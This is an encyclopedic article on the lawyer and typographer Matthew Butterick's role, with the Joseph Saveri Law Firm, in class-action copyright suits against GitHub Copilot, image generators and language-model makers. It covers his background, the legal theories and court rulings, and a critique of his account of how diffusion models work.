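# Matthew Butterick's role in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm AI lawsuits

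## Who Butterick is and how the partnership with the Saveri firm began

Matthew Butterick is an American typographer, programmer, author and lawyer. Since November 2022 he has represented programmers, visual artists and book authors in lawsuits against companies that make generative AI. He began this work with the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, a San Francisco firm known for class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same complaint. Their first case concerned GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant. Many others have sued since. By March 2026, the *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed 90 copyright suits connected with AI.

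### From fonts to the bar

Butterick graduated from Harvard in 1992 with a degree in visual and environmental studies, having also studied mathematics and letterpress printing. His first job was as a typeface designer and engineer at the Font Bureau, a type foundry, according to Type Network's *Matthew Butterick*. When the web arrived, he moved to San Francisco and founded Atomic Vision, a web-design company that grew to more than 25 employees and worked for CNET and Planned Parenthood, according to *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*, a late-2023 Bloomberg Law profile.

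According to most accounts, Butterick sold his studio, Atomic Vision, in 1999 to Red Hat, the leading American vendor of the Linux operating system. But a Red Hat spokesman told Salon at the time that the company had not acquired the studio, and confirmed only that Butterick and many of his staff now worked there (*Red Hat snags Atomic designers*, 1999). Butterick spent two formative years at Red Hat, whose business rested on open-source software, code that its authors publish for others to reuse under certain conditions. Microsoft was then campaigning against open source, arguing that such code was legally risky because it was full of other people's intellectual property. Two decades later, Butterick made much the same charge against Microsoft's Copilot.

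Burned out on the website business, Butterick moved to Los Angeles and went to law school at UCLA. California admitted him to practice on November 20, 2007, according to the State Bar's *Matthew Coffin Butterick # 250953*. He told the design writer Steven Heller that he represented people "steamrolled by bigger adversaries", including artists with disputes over rights or unpaid work. That interview, *Typographer at Law*, dates from when he was still taking such cases. The AI lawsuits are therefore less of a departure from his earlier work than they seem.

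Butterick became known for his writing on legal typography. A legal-writing professor had told him to hand in papers in Courier, a typewriter font, because courts required it, but he looked up the rules of several courts and found that they did not. In 2008 he started a website, *Typography for Lawyers*, on how to lay out a brief, and later turned it into a book. It won the Legal Writing Institute's Golden Pen Award in 2012. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sets its published opinions in Equity, one of his fonts. He also wrote *Practical Typography*, for general readers, and *Beautiful Racket*, about making programming languages. His open-source software includes Pollen, a system for publishing books on the web. As a programmer and author, Butterick belongs to the groups he now represents, and he writes on his law-practice site that AI companies copied his own work for their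 training datasets.

By then he had stopped practicing. His license went inactive on January 30, 2013.

### Saveri's email

Joseph Saveri is an antitrust lawyer whose father and uncle ran one of the early class-action practices in San Francisco. According to *'Me Against the World'*, a magazine profile of Saveri (Glynn, 2025), he left Lieff Cabraser, a large plaintiffs' firm, to open his own in 2012, and made Butterick's *Typography for Lawyers* required reading for the staff. He also bought one of Butterick's fonts, got in touch to compliment him, and then followed his blog.

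In June 2022 Butterick posted an essay there, *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, arguing that Copilot broke the licenses of the open-source code it was built on. His law license was inactive, and he added a disclaimer that he was not the reader's lawyer, "nor anyone's lawyer". Saveri read the essay and emailed to ask, as he later told Glynn, "You think there's a case there?" The two then spoke by phone several times. Butterick has many lawyers on his mailing list but says only Saveri contacted him.

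According to Glynn, Saveri's push led Butterick to reactivate the license, which he did on September 7, 2022. On October 17 he announced that he was investigating Copilot with Saveri and two other lawyers at the firm, Cadio Zirpoli and Travis Manfredi. They filed suit on November 3, less than five months after the essay.

Butterick now writes that he came back to the law "after 12 years away". The State Bar of California's dates show a gap of a little over nine and a half years in his license. He may be counting from when he stopped taking clients, which could well have been before his license status formally changed.

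### The eight cases

In November 2026, Butterick's site listed eight cases. The dates below are when he and his co-counsel filed their suits. Courts later merged some of them with suits by other lawyers, which is why some case names begin with "In re".

| Case | Plaintiffs | Product at issue | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. GitHub | Programmers, under pseudonyms | GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex | November 2022 |
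| Andersen v. Stability AI | Visual artists | Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and other image generators | January 2023 |
| In re OpenAI ChatGPT Litigation | Book authors | The language models behind ChatGPT | June 2023 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Book authors | LLaMA language models | July 2023 |
| Nazemian v. NVIDIA | Book authors | NeMo Megatron language models | 2024 |
| In re Mosaic LLM Litigation | Book authors | MPT language models, from a company Databricks bought | 2024 |
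| In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation | Visual artists | Google's image generator | 2024 |
| Hendrix v. Apple | Book authors | OpenELM and Apple Foundation Models | September 2025 |

Several of these lawsuits were still in progress in 2026. In April, a judge who had dismissed an earlier version of the complaint against Databricks refused to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Two weeks later, another judge let most of the NVIDIA case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

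Unlike Butterick's other AI lawsuits, the Apple case, Hendrix, did not begin with the Saveri firm. It was filed after Butterick spoke to Glynn in 2025 and credited Saveri with filing "seven huge class-action cases". The first page of the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) lists Butterick's own practice and Keller Rohrback, a Seattle firm, but not the Saveri firm. Further counsel appear in the signature block. According to Keller Rohrback's *Apple Intelligence*, the court has since merged the case with two others against Apple and appointed interim lead counsel on January 30, 2026. Butterick's practice was still on the plaintiffs' filings that April.

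### Who does what

Butterick practices through Butterick Law PC in Los Angeles and has never joined the Saveri firm. He serves as co-counsel, meaning that he and the firm jointly represent the same clients. He also sells legal and technical research to other firms with AI cases, so he may influence suits that do not carry his name, though nobody outside those firms can tell how many.

Saveri, rather than Butterick, has spoken in court, at least at the hearings reporters have described. When Bloomberg Law attended a hearing in the Meta case in late 2023, Saveri answered Judge Vince Chhabria's questions while Butterick sat in the courtroom. In September 2024, Chhabria told Saveri, "You and your team have barely been litigating the case", and said he would not let that team represent a class. Bloomberg Law's *Sarah Silverman Lawyers Get Judge's Harsh Rebuke in Meta AI Case* (2024) identifies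 Butterick as Saveri's co-counsel. In the remarks it quotes, Chhabria neither singles out Butterick nor exempts him.

Saveri's side of the partnership also had the formal lead in the authors' cases. The Saveri firm was lead counsel against Meta until a larger firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, took over after the judge's criticism, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim but has biting criticism* (2026). In the OpenAI case, the plaintiffs asked the court to appoint the Saveri firm interim lead counsel, but the judge denied the request (*Order Denying Motion to Appoint Interim Lead Counsel*, 2024). Boies Schiller appears to have taken the lead there too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

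Butterick's contribution is most visible outside the courtroom. He announced the Copilot suit in the first person on a website that he and the firm set up to explain the case. He and Saveri signed the site for the language-model suits together. Butterick also brought in the best-known plaintiff, the comedian Sarah Silverman, a friend from high school, and he gives interviews and press statements alongside Saveri.

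Who drafted the complaints, who chose the legal theories, and how the lawyers would divide a fee are all undocumented. Bloomberg Law and Glynn both interviewed Butterick, but neither addresses these questions. Glynn does note that Butterick had more experience in programming and writing than in court. He plausibly contributed the technical passages and Saveri the class-action elements, but that is a guess.

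### Did Butterick "invent" the first cases?

Butterick writes on his site that he "invented the first set of cases in the US" to challenge the legality of generative AI. He is claiming both that he invented the cases and that they were the first, and one claim is better supported than the other.

Butterick's claim to have been first is accurate. The Copilot complaint dates from November 3, 2022, and the artists' suit from January 13, 2023. A July chronology of the litigation in Fortune (2023) begins with the Copilot class action. Thomson Reuters had sued the startup Ross Intelligence in 2020 over material used to train an AI system, but that system was a legal search tool that did not generate text, and the suit was not a class action. Butterick (2022) was more cautious on the day of the Copilot filing, calling it the first US class action over the training and output of AI systems "as far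 as we know".

It is harder to defend the claim that Butterick "invented" these cases, at least alone. He was not the first to complain about Copilot and licenses, and he recalled on Lawyerist that programmers had noticed the problem within a week of the preview release. He added a forceful public argument, backed by training in both code and law. Saveri asked whether that argument could become a lawsuit, and he had a firm able to litigate it. The Daily Journal's *Joseph R. Saveri* (2023) presented the first two suits as Saveri's, with Butterick as co-counsel, while Fortune credited both men with organizing them. The strongest evidence against "invented" is Butterick's own remark to Glynn that Saveri "saw the possibility of these AI cases before anybody else". The two men started the cases together, and it is not clear that either would have done so alone.

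### The law behind the suits

A class action begins with a proposed class. The lawyers name a few plaintiffs and describe the group they want to represent, which in the Copilot case was "possibly millions" of GitHub users. Until a judge certifies the class, the court may appoint interim counsel to act for it. To certify the class, the judge must decide, among other things, whether the lawyers can adequately protect people they have never met, which is why Chhabria's warning in 2024 was so serious.

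An open-source license sets the terms under which others may reuse published code. Butterick prefers the MIT license for his own software because it is short and permissive. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter, and he cannot include GPL code in his MIT-licensed projects because he would be granting permissions he never received. The Copilot complaint relies on 11 popular licenses, all of which require anyone who reuses the code to credit the author and keep the copyright notice. Butterick believes that a person who ignores those conditions has no right to use the code.

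Training data is the text, code or images used to compute an AI model's parameters. Saveri and Butterick describe training as copying. In their account, the developer copies huge amounts of text and feeds it to the model, which adjusts its output until it resembles that text. AI companies prefer to compare training to a person learning from books. The difference matters because copyright law restricts copying but not learning.

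Some copying is legal without permission, though, under the US doctrine of fair use, which courts apply case by case. They consider whether the new use transforms the original, whether it is commercial, what kind of work the original is, how much of it was taken, and how the use harms the original's market. The companies' favorite precedent is the Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a searchable database. Butterick replies that Google's index points readers to the book, whereas an AI model produces a substitute for it. Companies raise the fair use defense throughout this litigation. Apple (2026) opened its answer in the Hendrix case by stating, "The conduct at issue in this lawsuit is fair use, not copyright infringement." Butterick conceded in his first essay that if training is fair use, the conditions in an open-source license cannot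 forbid it, although he thought the output might still break the law.

The programmers also rely on section 1202(b) of the US copyright code, which restricts removing copyright management information (CMI) when the person removing it knows, or should know, that this will aid infringement. CMI means the author names, copyright notices and license terms attached to a work, which is roughly what open-source licenses require users to keep. If Copilot reproduces someone's function without the notice at the top, the programmers can therefore allege both a breach of the license and removal of CMI.

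The artists and authors relied more on the idea of a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or the film of a novel. The owner of the original has the right to control derivative works. Butterick and Saveri argued that an AI model and everything it produces are derivative works of all its training data.

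## The GitHub Copilot essay, investigation and lawsuit

### The June 2022 essay

Copilot works inside a code editor. Based on what the programmer has typed, such as the name of a function, it suggests the code to follow, from the rest of a line to a whole block. OpenAI built the underlying model, Codex. Microsoft released Copilot in June 2022 after a year-long preview, and Butterick published *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* the same week.

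Butterick first tested Copilot by typing the name of a JavaScript function that should find the nth prime number, and Copilot filled in the rest. Its code relied on a second function, `isPrime`, that did not exist, so Butterick typed that name too, and Copilot wrote a loop that tries dividing a number by every smaller one. He judged this the work of "a talented 12-year-old" and was not sure that it ran correctly. The two functions together do give the right answer, though slowly, but `isPrime` on its own wrongly counts 1 as a prime. Butterick had a stronger case against one of Copilot's marketing demos, a Java test for a prime-checking function. The demo tried ten numbers, all of them prime, so a function that always returned "true" would have passed.

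None of this showed that Copilot copied anyone's code. The essay's legal argument is separate and concerns missing author and license information. Microsoft said it had trained the model on "billions of lines of public code", which came under many licenses, some incompatible. A user who accepts a suggestion sees no author or license, and so cannot tell whether the code is under the MIT license, the GPL, or no license at all. Butterick wrote that Copilot "completely severs the connection" between the code that goes in and the code that comes out.

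Microsoft left that problem to its users. It advised them to treat Copilot's suggestions like any other code they had not written, which included "IP scanning", or checking for other people's intellectual property. Butterick objected that users could not do this, because Microsoft gave them none of the information they needed. He conceded that finishing a single line probably causes no license violations worth worrying about, but all 14 examples on Copilot's landing page showed it writing blocks of code.

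As a remedy, Butterick proposed that Copilot keep the license attached to each chunk of code as it passed through the model. Users could then see where every part of a suggestion came from, or ask for a function built only from MIT-licensed code. He compared this to the chain of custody for trial evidence, where lawyers must show where an item came from before a court will rely on it.

This is hard because a trained model does not store code in chunks that could carry a label. Training adjusts the same parameters for every example, and those parameters together produce each suggestion. Butterick anticipated this objection and replied that he did not assume the limits of current systems would last. A more practical version would compare suggestions with an index of public code. This would catch close copies but could not identify the sources of other suggestions.

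The essay is less hostile to AI than its title suggests. Butterick opposed new open-source licenses that forbid AI training, because open source had never restricted what people use code for and such a ban would also apply to better-behaved AI systems. He thought obstructing technological progress would be self-defeating for open-source authors.

### What happened to the predictions

Butterick expected companies to ban Copilot quickly. He considered a ban the only defensible policy because any suggestion might contain a hidden license violation. He predicted that companies that tried a compromise would sooner or later find "a giant license violation" and quietly give up.

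In late February 2026 he added a note to the essay conceding that this "has not come true". He described the original prediction as one about "fastidious" organizations, though in 2022 he had expected a ban to become the official policy of software organizations generally. He still thought the legal question was open, and quoted the programming-language engineer Chris Lattner, who said an AI that wrote a C compiler had "effectively translated large swaths" of two existing compilers, LLVM and GCC. As the tools improved, the worry had shifted from verbatim copying to something closer to paraphrase.

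Butterick was closer with another prediction, that regulators, probably in the EU first, would require AI developers to show how outputs connect to inputs. In April 2023 he noted that the EU was proposing mandatory transparency about AI datasets. This supports his prediction that the EU would move first, but a list of a model's training data does not let anyone trace a particular output to its source.

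Other updates describe where he hosted his own code. Six days after the essay, he reported that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, was calling on authors to leave GitHub. Butterick agreed, and within about a month he had tried two other hosts and then set up his own server. Running the server took too much of his time, so in January 2025 he moved to GitLab, a commercial rival of GitHub that he had earlier accused of "slouching toward AI".

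### The investigation site

On October 17, 2022, Butterick put up a site that asked programmers to help investigate Copilot and set out the legal argument more carefully than the essay had. Anyone who uses open-source code, he wrote, must either obey the license or rely on an exception to it, such as fair use. Obeying the licenses would have required Microsoft and OpenAI to publish a great many attributions, and he could find none, so he concluded that they must be relying on fair use. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said during the preview that training on public data was fair use.

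Friedman had also said that case law supported this. According to the Conservancy's director, Bradley Kuhn, whose account Butterick quotes, the group privately asked Friedman and other Microsoft and GitHub representatives for solid legal references in June 2021, and "They provided none." Butterick concluded that none existed. The silence proves little by itself, since a company might have other reasons not to share its legal reasoning with a critic. But Butterick was right that no US court had squarely decided whether AI training is fair use, and he accepted that a court might eventually approve some kinds of training and reject others.

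The site also included an example of copying, which the essay had lacked. That week Tim Davis, a professor at Texas A&M, had shown Copilot reproducing large chunks of his code verbatim. One of his prompts was a comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose "in the style of Tim Davis". Because a prompt like that invites imitation, the result is little evidence of how often copying happens in ordinary use, but it does show that the model could reproduce identifiable code without its license.

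From such cases Butterick argued that Copilot was "merely a convenient alternative interface to a large corpus of open-source code". That description fits the Davis example well but fits most of Copilot's other suggestions less well. Friedman had compared Copilot to a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run and whose output belongs to the person using it. Butterick answered that a compiler changes the form of the user's own code without adding anyone else's.

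He had also changed his mind about the harm. In June he was "not worried" about Copilot's effect on open source, mostly because he expected companies to reject it, but in October he wrote that he had been missing the bigger picture. Open-source authors seldom earn money from their code, but they gain a community of people who test it, report problems and contribute improvements. A programmer who gets the same code from Copilot never learns that the project exists. Butterick argued that projects would lose these communities over time, and he called Copilot "a parasite". He wrote that leaving GitHub would not protect anyone, because the fair use argument would apply to public code anywhere on the internet.

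He also expected Copilot to get worse as the projects it depended on declined, but AI coding tools have become far better. His argument about communities has held up longer. In January 2026 Butterick cited an economics paper, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, which concludes that AI makes existing code easier to build on but weakens the engagement that rewards its maintainers. The paper also finds that open source cannot survive widespread AI adoption if developers' income depends entirely on direct contact with users. Many projects, including those Butterick described, do not depend on income.

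### The lawsuits of November 2022

The lawyers filed the first suit on November 3, 2022, in federal court in San Francisco, against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. A week later they filed a second on behalf of two more programmers, with similar claims. Butterick (2022) announced both on a new case website and alleged there that Copilot relied on "unprecedented open-source software piracy". The 11 licenses at issue include the MIT license, the GPL and the Apache license.

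The programmers' lawyers had received threatening messages, and Judge Jon Tigar, who has the case, allowed the plaintiffs to remain anonymous to the public.

The programmers' claims included breach of the licenses, removal of copyright management information, fraud, unfair competition, negligence, interference with contracts and violations of California's consumer privacy law, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, although that was the obvious claim.

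Butterick had just argued in public that Microsoft's whole position rested on fair use. The suit probably left out a copyright infringement claim partly because this made the fair use defense harder to raise. Programmers also generally have to register a US work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few people register the code they give away. Without an infringement claim, the case depended heavily on the copyright management information (CMI) claim, under a provision of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

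The CMI claim was also where the money was. The DMCA sets minimum damages of $2,500 per violation, with no need to prove a loss. In the complaint, the lawyers started from 1.2 million Copilot users and assumed that each had received at least one unlawful suggestion. They counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing author's name, copyright notice and license terms:

1,200,000 users × 1 suggestion × 3 violations × $2,500 = $9 billion

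Counting one missing header as three violations triples the total, and a court that counted it once would arrive at $3 billion. The assumption of one unlawful suggestion per user is harder to judge. GitHub reported at the time that about 1% of suggestions contained a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matched the training data. GitHub presented this as reassuringly rare, but someone who used Copilot every day would see hundreds of suggestions and would probably get a match before long. A match is not necessarily a violation, because many short passages of code are standard phrases that no one owns, and the 1% figure does not separate these from code like Davis's.

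### The identicality requirement

Judge Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023 but let the main CMI claim continue. In January 2024 he dismissed that claim too. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) explains that the snippets Copilot produced were not identical to the programmers' software, so they were not copies from which anyone had removed CMI. The programmers then amended their complaint to include "essentially verbatim" reproductions of their own code. In June 2024 Tigar ruled that they had still not plausibly alleged identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). This time he dismissed the claim with prejudice, meaning they could not amend it again.

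The rule he applied is the identicality requirement. Suppose a programmer publishes this function:

```python
# Copyright 2021 A. Author. MIT License.
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

and an AI tool later suggests this one:

```python
def total(costs):
    amount = 0
    for c in costs:
        amount += c
    return amount
```

The second function does the same thing in the same order, with new variable names and no copyright notice. (A function this short would probably not qualify for copyright, so the example stands in for one several hundred lines long.) Under an identicality requirement, the programmer has no CMI claim because the second version is not an exact copy of the first. If the tool had kept the original variable names and dropped only the first line, the claim could go ahead.

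The plaintiffs thought this rule made evasion too easy. Copyright law normally treats a close imitation as a copy, and the DMCA's ban on removing CMI does not contain the word "identical". The opposing worry is that if a missing notice is enough, anyone who writes something similar to an existing work, such as a programmer who writes a familiar function from scratch, could face a claim for "removing" a notice that was never there.

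Judges in other cases had disagreed about the rule, and on September 27, 2024, Tigar allowed an appeal on it before the rest of the case had finished. The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists briefs from outside groups on both sides. The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations supported the programmers. Two technology trade groups, a group of law professors, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Authors Alliance supported the companies.

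### The Ninth Circuit decides

The court heard the case on February 11, 2026. Jesse Panuccio of Boies Schiller Flexner argued for the programmers, whose other lawyers included Butterick and Saveri. Panuccio contended that the companies strip out CMI both when training their models and when the models produce code, according to a report quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). Reporters' impressions of the judges differed somewhat. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) described them as unsure where to draw the line, while Miller and Robertson's headline, *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel* (2026), was the more accurate forecast.

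On September 16, 2026, a three-judge panel ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Writing for the panel, Judge Eric Miller (2026) found that they had the right to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But by their own account of how Copilot works, he wrote, it does not remove CMI from an existing copy and instead creates "new works that never contained that information".

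This reasoning applies even when the output is identical to the original. In the example above, a tool's maker could still escape liability if the tool reproduced the first function exactly, without the notice, but had generated the lines afresh. The programmer would need facts showing that someone removed the notice from a copy. Tigar had asked how closely the output matched the original, while the appeals court asked whether anyone had removed anything. The appeals court's test may be harder for programmers to meet, since even a perfect match is not enough by itself, but it could help some of them because the match no longer has to be perfect. As CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges, similarity can still serve as circumstantial evidence of removal.

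The panel's decision did not go as far as CCIA, one of the trade groups that had backed the companies, claimed when it announced that the court had saved AI training. The programmers had a second theory, that the companies removed CMI from code while preparing it for training, which fits the words of the statute better than the theory about output. Their opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), has a section headed "Defendants Intentionally Remove Plaintiffs' CMI from Their Licensed Code". The panel refused to consider this theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that they had not made it clear enough that they were pursuing it. The forfeiture is surprising, since Butterick's investigation site had treated training and output as separate legal problems before the lawsuit, and Contreras lists removal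 during training first among the developers' claims. Other plaintiffs can still raise the theory.

The EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the decision a big win for "internet users and programmers". The plaintiffs, who were also programmers, wanted credit for their work. The EFF objected that the DMCA never created a general right to be credited, and that Butterick's side was trying to stretch a narrow rule into one. The court's reading of "remove" supports that objection, at least for model-generated code.

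Two claims for breach of contract survive because they were not part of the appeal. They concern the terms on which programmers shared their code, which is roughly where the essay began. They are worth much less, because the $9 billion estimate depended entirely on the DMCA's fixed damages. Contract law usually compensates people for what they have lost, and it is hard to put a price on a missing credit in software that was free. No court has ruled in this case on whether Microsoft can rely on fair use, nearly four years after Butterick wrote that it must be doing so.

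## The lawsuits over image generators and language models

Unlike the programmers who sued over Copilot, the artists and authors who sued later claimed copyright infringement. Their cases therefore raise two questions that the Copilot case has not resolved: whether an AI model is itself a copy of its training data, and whether training is fair use.

### The artists' suit

On January 13, 2023, ten weeks after the first Copilot filing, Butterick and the Saveri firm sued on behalf of three artists. The plaintiffs were Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*; Kelly McKernan, a watercolor painter in Nashville; and Karla Ortiz, who has worked on films, television and video games. The defendants were Stability AI, the London company that had released the image generator Stable Diffusion the previous August; Midjourney, which sells its own image generator; and DeviantArt, a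 large online artist community that had launched a paid app built on Stable Diffusion.

Butterick (2023) made much the same complaint as before on a new case website, saying that the companies had trained their systems on copyrighted work with "no consent, no credit, and no compensation". McKernan had found their own portfolio in the training data using the search tool Have I Been Trained?, and told Bloomberg Law they might quit art if the lawsuit failed. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had answered "There are no laws specifically about that" when asked about the ethics of copying on this scale.

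Butterick valued the five billion images in the dataset at $1 each, or roughly $5 billion in total, and noted that this was ten times the value of the largest art theft in history. That figure depends on all five billion being under copyright, but elsewhere on the page he claimed this of only "millions—and possibly billions".

### How Butterick explained diffusion

Most of Butterick's site explains how Stable Diffusion works, because the broadest legal claim depends on it. During training, the software adds visual static, or noise, to an image in small steps until nothing else is left. According to Butterick, the AI "records how the addition of noise changes the image" at each step and can then run the steps backwards, removing noise until it arrives at a copy of the original.

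He illustrated this with a diagram from the Stanford researchers who invented the technique in 2015. It shows a blue spiral dissolving into noise and then re-forming as a red spiral, slightly fuzzy in places. Butterick called the red spiral a "lossy copy", like an MP3 or JPEG file, which saves space by dropping small details.

Interpolation, or mathematical blending, came next. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley blended compressed versions of two photographs of faces. Butterick calls these compressed versions latent images. The result looked like one convincing person, whereas a pixel-by-pixel blend of the photographs looked like two transparencies laid over each other. Butterick argued that copyright law should treat the two methods alike, since both make a derivative work from two source images.

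The last piece was conditioning, a way to steer the removal of noise with extra information, which researchers in Munich found in 2022. The information is usually a short text prompt, such as "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream". Butterick described the prompt as "a layer of magical misdirection" that makes it harder, though not impossible, to get obvious copies out.

Butterick concluded that Stable Diffusion is "a 21st-century collage tool". He argued that because all of its visual information comes from the training images, everything it produces must be a work derived from them, "regardless of outward appearance".

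Several steps in this account are wrong. The software adds random noise but doesn't keep a record of it for each image, so there is no stored sequence to run backwards. In training, the model predicts the noise in a noisy picture, and its errors are used to slightly adjust parameters that it uses for every picture. To generate an image, the model starts from new random noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts.

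Butterick also misread the spiral. Each dot in the Stanford diagram is a separate piece of training data, and together the dots form a spiral. The red dots are new ones that fall into the same pattern. The diagram therefore shows a model learning the overall shape of a dataset, which is close to what the companies say their models do. The Berkeley researchers made the blended faces by feeding in two photographs they had chosen, whereas someone who types a prompt about a dog supplies no photographs to blend.

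In a note on the site, Butterick defended the comparison with JPEG and MP3 as "mathematically deliberate". Both formats use Fourier transformation, and he called the type of neural network inside Stable Diffusion a conceptual descendant of that technique, though a shared mathematical origin does not show what the model stores.

### About one byte per image

A simpler test is to compare the size of the model with the size of its training data. The original Stable Diffusion file takes up about 4.3 gigabytes. Using Butterick's count of the training images:

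4.3 billion bytes ÷ 5 billion images ≈ 0.9 bytes per image

Stability trained the model mainly on a subset of about 2.3 billion images, which raises the figure to about two bytes per image. One byte can record the brightness of a single gray pixel. The file is also too small to hold the latent images that Butterick's account requires. In Stable Diffusion, the compressed version of one standard picture is 16,384 numbers. Even at one byte per number, five billion such images would fill about 82 terabytes, about 19,000 times the size of the model. Stable Diffusion therefore cannot contain usable copies of all, or even most, of its training images.

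The model does contain copies of some training images. One byte per image is only an average, and a picture that appears hundreds of times in the training data can affect the model much more than one that appears once. Less than three weeks after the artists sued, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the dataset, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and found about 100 near-exact copies of training images. That is roughly 3 in every 10,000 of the images most likely to have been memorized. The method could detect only close matches, so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be enormously higher to support the claim that every output is a collage.

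In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether models contain copies, and reached different results. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it does not store the photographs. A Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that German song lyrics memorized in a language model's parameters were reproductions. The results differed partly because ChatGPT had returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. The claim on Butterick's site would therefore be much more defensible if it were limited to works that a model has demonstrably memorized.

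### Judge Orrick's two rulings

Judge William Orrick, who has the artists' case, became the first federal judge to rule on whether claims of this kind could go forward on October 30, 2023, according to Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. A judge at that stage asks only whether the defendants would have broken the law if the alleged facts were true. Orrick still dismissed most of the complaint, partly because McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights. He also found it unclear whether the artists were alleging that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies or something else, and he doubted that an image could be a derivative work if it did not resemble the original. Only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered work for training survived, though he allowed the artists to amend their complaint.

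The artists filed an amended complaint with more plaintiffs, another defendant (Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion) and examples of outputs that they said looked like their work. A claim by Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, also helped their case. He had boasted that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Taken literally, this was as impossible as the collage theory, but the similarity made it awkward for Stability to call that theory absurd.

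On August 12, 2024, Orrick let copyright claims proceed against all four companies. He found it plausible that the model itself could be an infringing copy, and that distributing it could therefore amount to distributing the artists' work. Both theories depend on whether the works exist inside the model in some form, a question he left for later. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as writing that the type of infringement claim "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". The ruling allowed the artists to try to prove Butterick's account without endorsing it.

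The artists' trial was due to begin in September 2026, but it now has no date. Judge Orrick will hear arguments on September 29, 2027, about whether to certify the class and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists asked for the latest delay, and Stability opposed it.

### The authors and Sarah Silverman

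Butterick and Saveri turned to language models in late June 2023, when they sued OpenAI on behalf of the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad. On July 7 they sued both OpenAI and Meta on behalf of the authors Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey.

Butterick enlisted Silverman, his school friend, to help publicize the cases, according to Bloomberg Law. She had already spoken out against film studios replacing people with AI, and her memoir *The Bedwetter* was among the books in the training data. She also trusted Butterick, whom she remembered on her podcast as a boy who was "smarter than all the teachers—and the teachers know it". Her involvement brought the cases attention. Fortune called hers the "highest-profile suits" of the wave, and headlines about the Meta case still used her name years later. Her fame made no difference to the legal argument, since her claim was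 the same as that of any other author whose book was in the dataset.

Saveri and Butterick were more careful on the case website for the authors than on the one for the artists. They concentrated on the copying during training and on where the books came from, and did not write that a language model stores compressed copies of its training data. They thought the books probably came from "shadow libraries", sites that distribute pirated books. They cited research from MIT and Cornell that ranked books among the most useful training data, and described generative AI as "human intelligence, repackaged and divorced from its creators".

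By March 2024 they had added suits against NVIDIA and Databricks, and the site listed seven authors. NVIDIA had trained its NeMo Megatron models on The Pile, a public dataset. MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023, had used another, RedPajama. Both datasets included thousands of copyrighted books. In the Databricks case, the authors want the court to order damages and the destruction of infringing works, according to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*.

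### "My head explodes"

The complaint against Meta went further than the website and applied the collage theory to text. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors claimed that Meta's LLaMA model was itself a derivative work of their books and that its outputs were unlawful copies.

At the hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria responded to this argument by telling Saveri, "My head explodes trying to understand that." On November 20, 2023, he dismissed every claim Meta had asked him to dismiss, leaving only the claim that Meta had copied the books to train LLaMA, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). He called the idea that the model was a derivative work "nonsensical", because a set of parameters does not recast or adapt anyone's novel. The plaintiffs had also not pointed to any outputs that resembled their books.

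Chhabria's ruling and Orrick's later one conflict less than they seem to. It is hard to see how a file of numbers could adapt thousands of books at once, as a derivative work would have to. But a file can contain a copy of a book if someone can extract the text, a possibility Orrick left open.

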